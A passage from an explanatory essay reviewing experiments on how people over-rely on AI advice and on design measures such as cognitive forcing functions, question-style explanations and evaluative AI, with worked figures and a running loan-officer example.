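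On visual puzzles, however, LLM explanations did not improve accuracy. In one experiment, 27 people solved puzzles alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw an explanation, either written or as a highlighted picture. Their accuracy was 37.0% alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer, and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. Their confidence rose only after the explanation, from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5.

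The difference between the two tasks fits the idea that the effort of checking an explanation matters. A reader can compare a written argument with the text of a logic problem, but has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture. Yet explanations by human experts should have been about as easy to check, and people who saw them got only 55.5% of the logic problems right. Each group had only 20 people. The paper also gives identical test statistics for overall accuracy and for recovery from wrong advice, probably because of a copying error. This makes the size of the improvement on wrong advice less certain.

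### Thinking before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they can read a persuasive answer. Designers call these measures cognitive forcing functions, a term from medicine, where examples include checklists and compulsory pauses. Asking users for their own answer first is meant to prevent anchoring, which *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes as the influence of an AI's recommendation on people who have not yet formed their own judgment.

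The best-known test predates the widespread use of chatbots. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI offered suggestions with explanations and was right 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. Results did not differ significantly among these three forcing designs, so the table combines them.

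| Chose the right ingredient to remove | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Questions the AI got right (calculated) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Forcing more than tripled accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong, but people still did much worse on them than those who had no AI. Forcing made no significant difference across all questions, because it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong but lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, and the AI was right on three-quarters of the questions. The researchers did not report the last row, which is calculated from the other two rows and the AI's accuracy. If the two effects stayed the same as the AI's accuracy changed, forcing would raise overall accuracy when the AI was right less than about 79% of the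 time and lower it when the AI was right more often. This threshold is approximate because the 5 points come from rounded averages.

More recent results are mixed. In *Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025), 159 people predicted other people's incomes. Those who answered first and then saw an AI's prediction were more accurate and better calibrated than those without AI. But *Beyond Awareness* attributes the improvement to excessive agreement with the AI rather than critical assessment of its advice. The experiment did not compare answering first with always seeing the advice immediately, so it can't show whether answering first reduced agreement. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people assessing psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

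Answering a question before seeing a chatbot's advice isn't enough to make people resist it. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, everyone answered first, and most still ended up with the chatbot's answer. However, the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and no group saw its advice first, so the experiments can't show whether answering first reduced its influence.

### Questions and evidence instead of a verdict

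A question can direct the user's attention to a weak point without giving the answer. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry et al., 2023), 204 people judged whether statements on divisive subjects were logically valid. They recognised flawed statements more often when an AI phrased its explanation as a question than when it gave the explanation directly. But the AI was always right, so the experiment did not test misleading questions. If the chatbot asks Ben whether a ratio of 1.2 meets the bank's limit, he will think about it, answer "no" and refuse the loan.

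The kind of question seems to matter. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested different prompts on people writing with an LLM whose plans and drafts sometimes contained errors. People overlooked errors least often when the prompts concerned the plan's assumptions and most often when they were "what if" questions. This was the only significant difference between groups in overlooked errors. The study is one of the few tests on writing. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) points out that most earlier studies used multiple-choice questions, where it is easy to tell whether someone has followed wrong advice. It is harder to tell in a draft, where a person may accept the argument, change the wording and keep one false claim.

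Tim Miller proposed a more thorough change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023). In what he calls evaluative AI, the system doesn't have to recommend anything. It can suggest possibilities or rule out unlikely ones, but the user chooses which to examine and asks for the evidence for and against each. Ben might start with "approve", read the evidence on both sides, and then do the same for "refuse".

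*From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations and with explanations that came without a recommendation. People were significantly less likely to reject correct AI advice when they saw evidence for each possibility than when they saw only explanations. This result doesn't show whether they also got better at resisting wrong advice.

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) describes a version in which the evidence appears only if the user asks for it. This leaves the user in control, but he may stop looking at evidence too early. If Ben already thinks he should refuse, he may ask only for reasons to refuse, and would then see the same kind of one-sided evidence that kept people from finding the rule in the number game.

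Offering people two answers without reasons is not enough to keep them reasoning, because it gives them little to weigh. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers. On questions where the model had low confidence, this raised accuracy well above the unaided level if the model was right, but brought no meaningful gain if it was wrong. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

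A recommendation can also explain where the user is likely to go wrong. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) reports that explaining how the AI's choice differed from a person's likely choice improved people's own skills more than ordinary explanations did, without making their decisions less accurate. A chatbot that had noticed the flood repair could tell Ben, "You may have used the reported profit, but the repair won't happen again." That explanation would also help him with the next application.

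### What the extra effort costs

Suppose Ben makes 40 decisions a day and has to wait 30 seconds for advice on each, which adds up to 20 minutes. Suppose also that forcing affects him as it affected the participants in the meal experiment. If the AI is right on 30 of the 40 decisions, he will get about two more right among the 10 where the AI is wrong and one or two fewer among the 30 where it is right, so he gains almost nothing. If the AI is right on 36, he will on average make about one more mistake than he would without the wait.

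Sources took less time because people used them selectively. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources to a bare answer slowed people by about 11 seconds when the LLM was right and 30 seconds when it was wrong. They seem to have spent the extra time mostly where there was a conflict to resolve.

Users may also dislike being made to think. Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice, though the average differences were small. On five-point scales, people rated their wish to use the system often at 3.62 with forcing and 3.78 without it, and their trust at 3.72 with forcing and 3.91 without it. Neither difference was significant, but people did find the forcing designs significantly more complex. A paid participant who answers a dozen questions may tolerate a delay that would annoy Ben by the end of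 a week.

Another concern is that forcing mostly helps people who already enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Buçinca and colleagues' results support this under one way of scoring the answers but not another. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of people who chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement from 2% to 11% among those high in this trait, and from 3% to 6% among those low in it, though the smaller rise could be chance. When only the ingredient to remove was scored, the two groups gained about equally on these questions, going from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group.

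Cau and Spano found that people high in need for cognition, meaning those who enjoy thinking, had a higher opinion of their own abilities but were no more accurate. Decisions were more accurate among people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking, which includes a willingness to weigh evidence against a favoured belief.

There is also the moral objection that making someone think harder for her own good is paternalistic if she would rather just have the answer. When the accountant asks a chatbot about her own career, she can reasonably object to a compulsory wait, as she could to a doctor who wouldn't name a drug until she had guessed one. The objection is weaker for Ben, because his mistakes harm the café. A bank that makes him record his own answer first is protecting its customers rather than Ben.

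For personal decisions, the accountant could choose for herself when her chatbot asks for her view before giving advice. She might turn that setting on for questions about work or money, and off when she only wants a train time. In the meal experiment, a button that people could click whenever they liked did not do significantly worse than a compulsory wait, although the groups may have been too small to reveal a difference. If the button works about as well, there is little reason to impose the wait.

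Developers could also ask people to reason only about doubtful cases. Cohen and colleagues calculated what would have happened on their visual puzzles if the system had decided the answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the next, and had left the other puzzles to people who could see its probabilities. Accuracy would have been 69.5%, compared with 60.5% when those people decided every puzzle. The researchers calculated this after the experiment and did not test the rule on new people. The rule would also have prevented people from correcting the AI's high-confidence mistakes. When the AI was wrong, the final answer would have been right 31.2% of the time, compared with 37.5% when people decided every puzzle.
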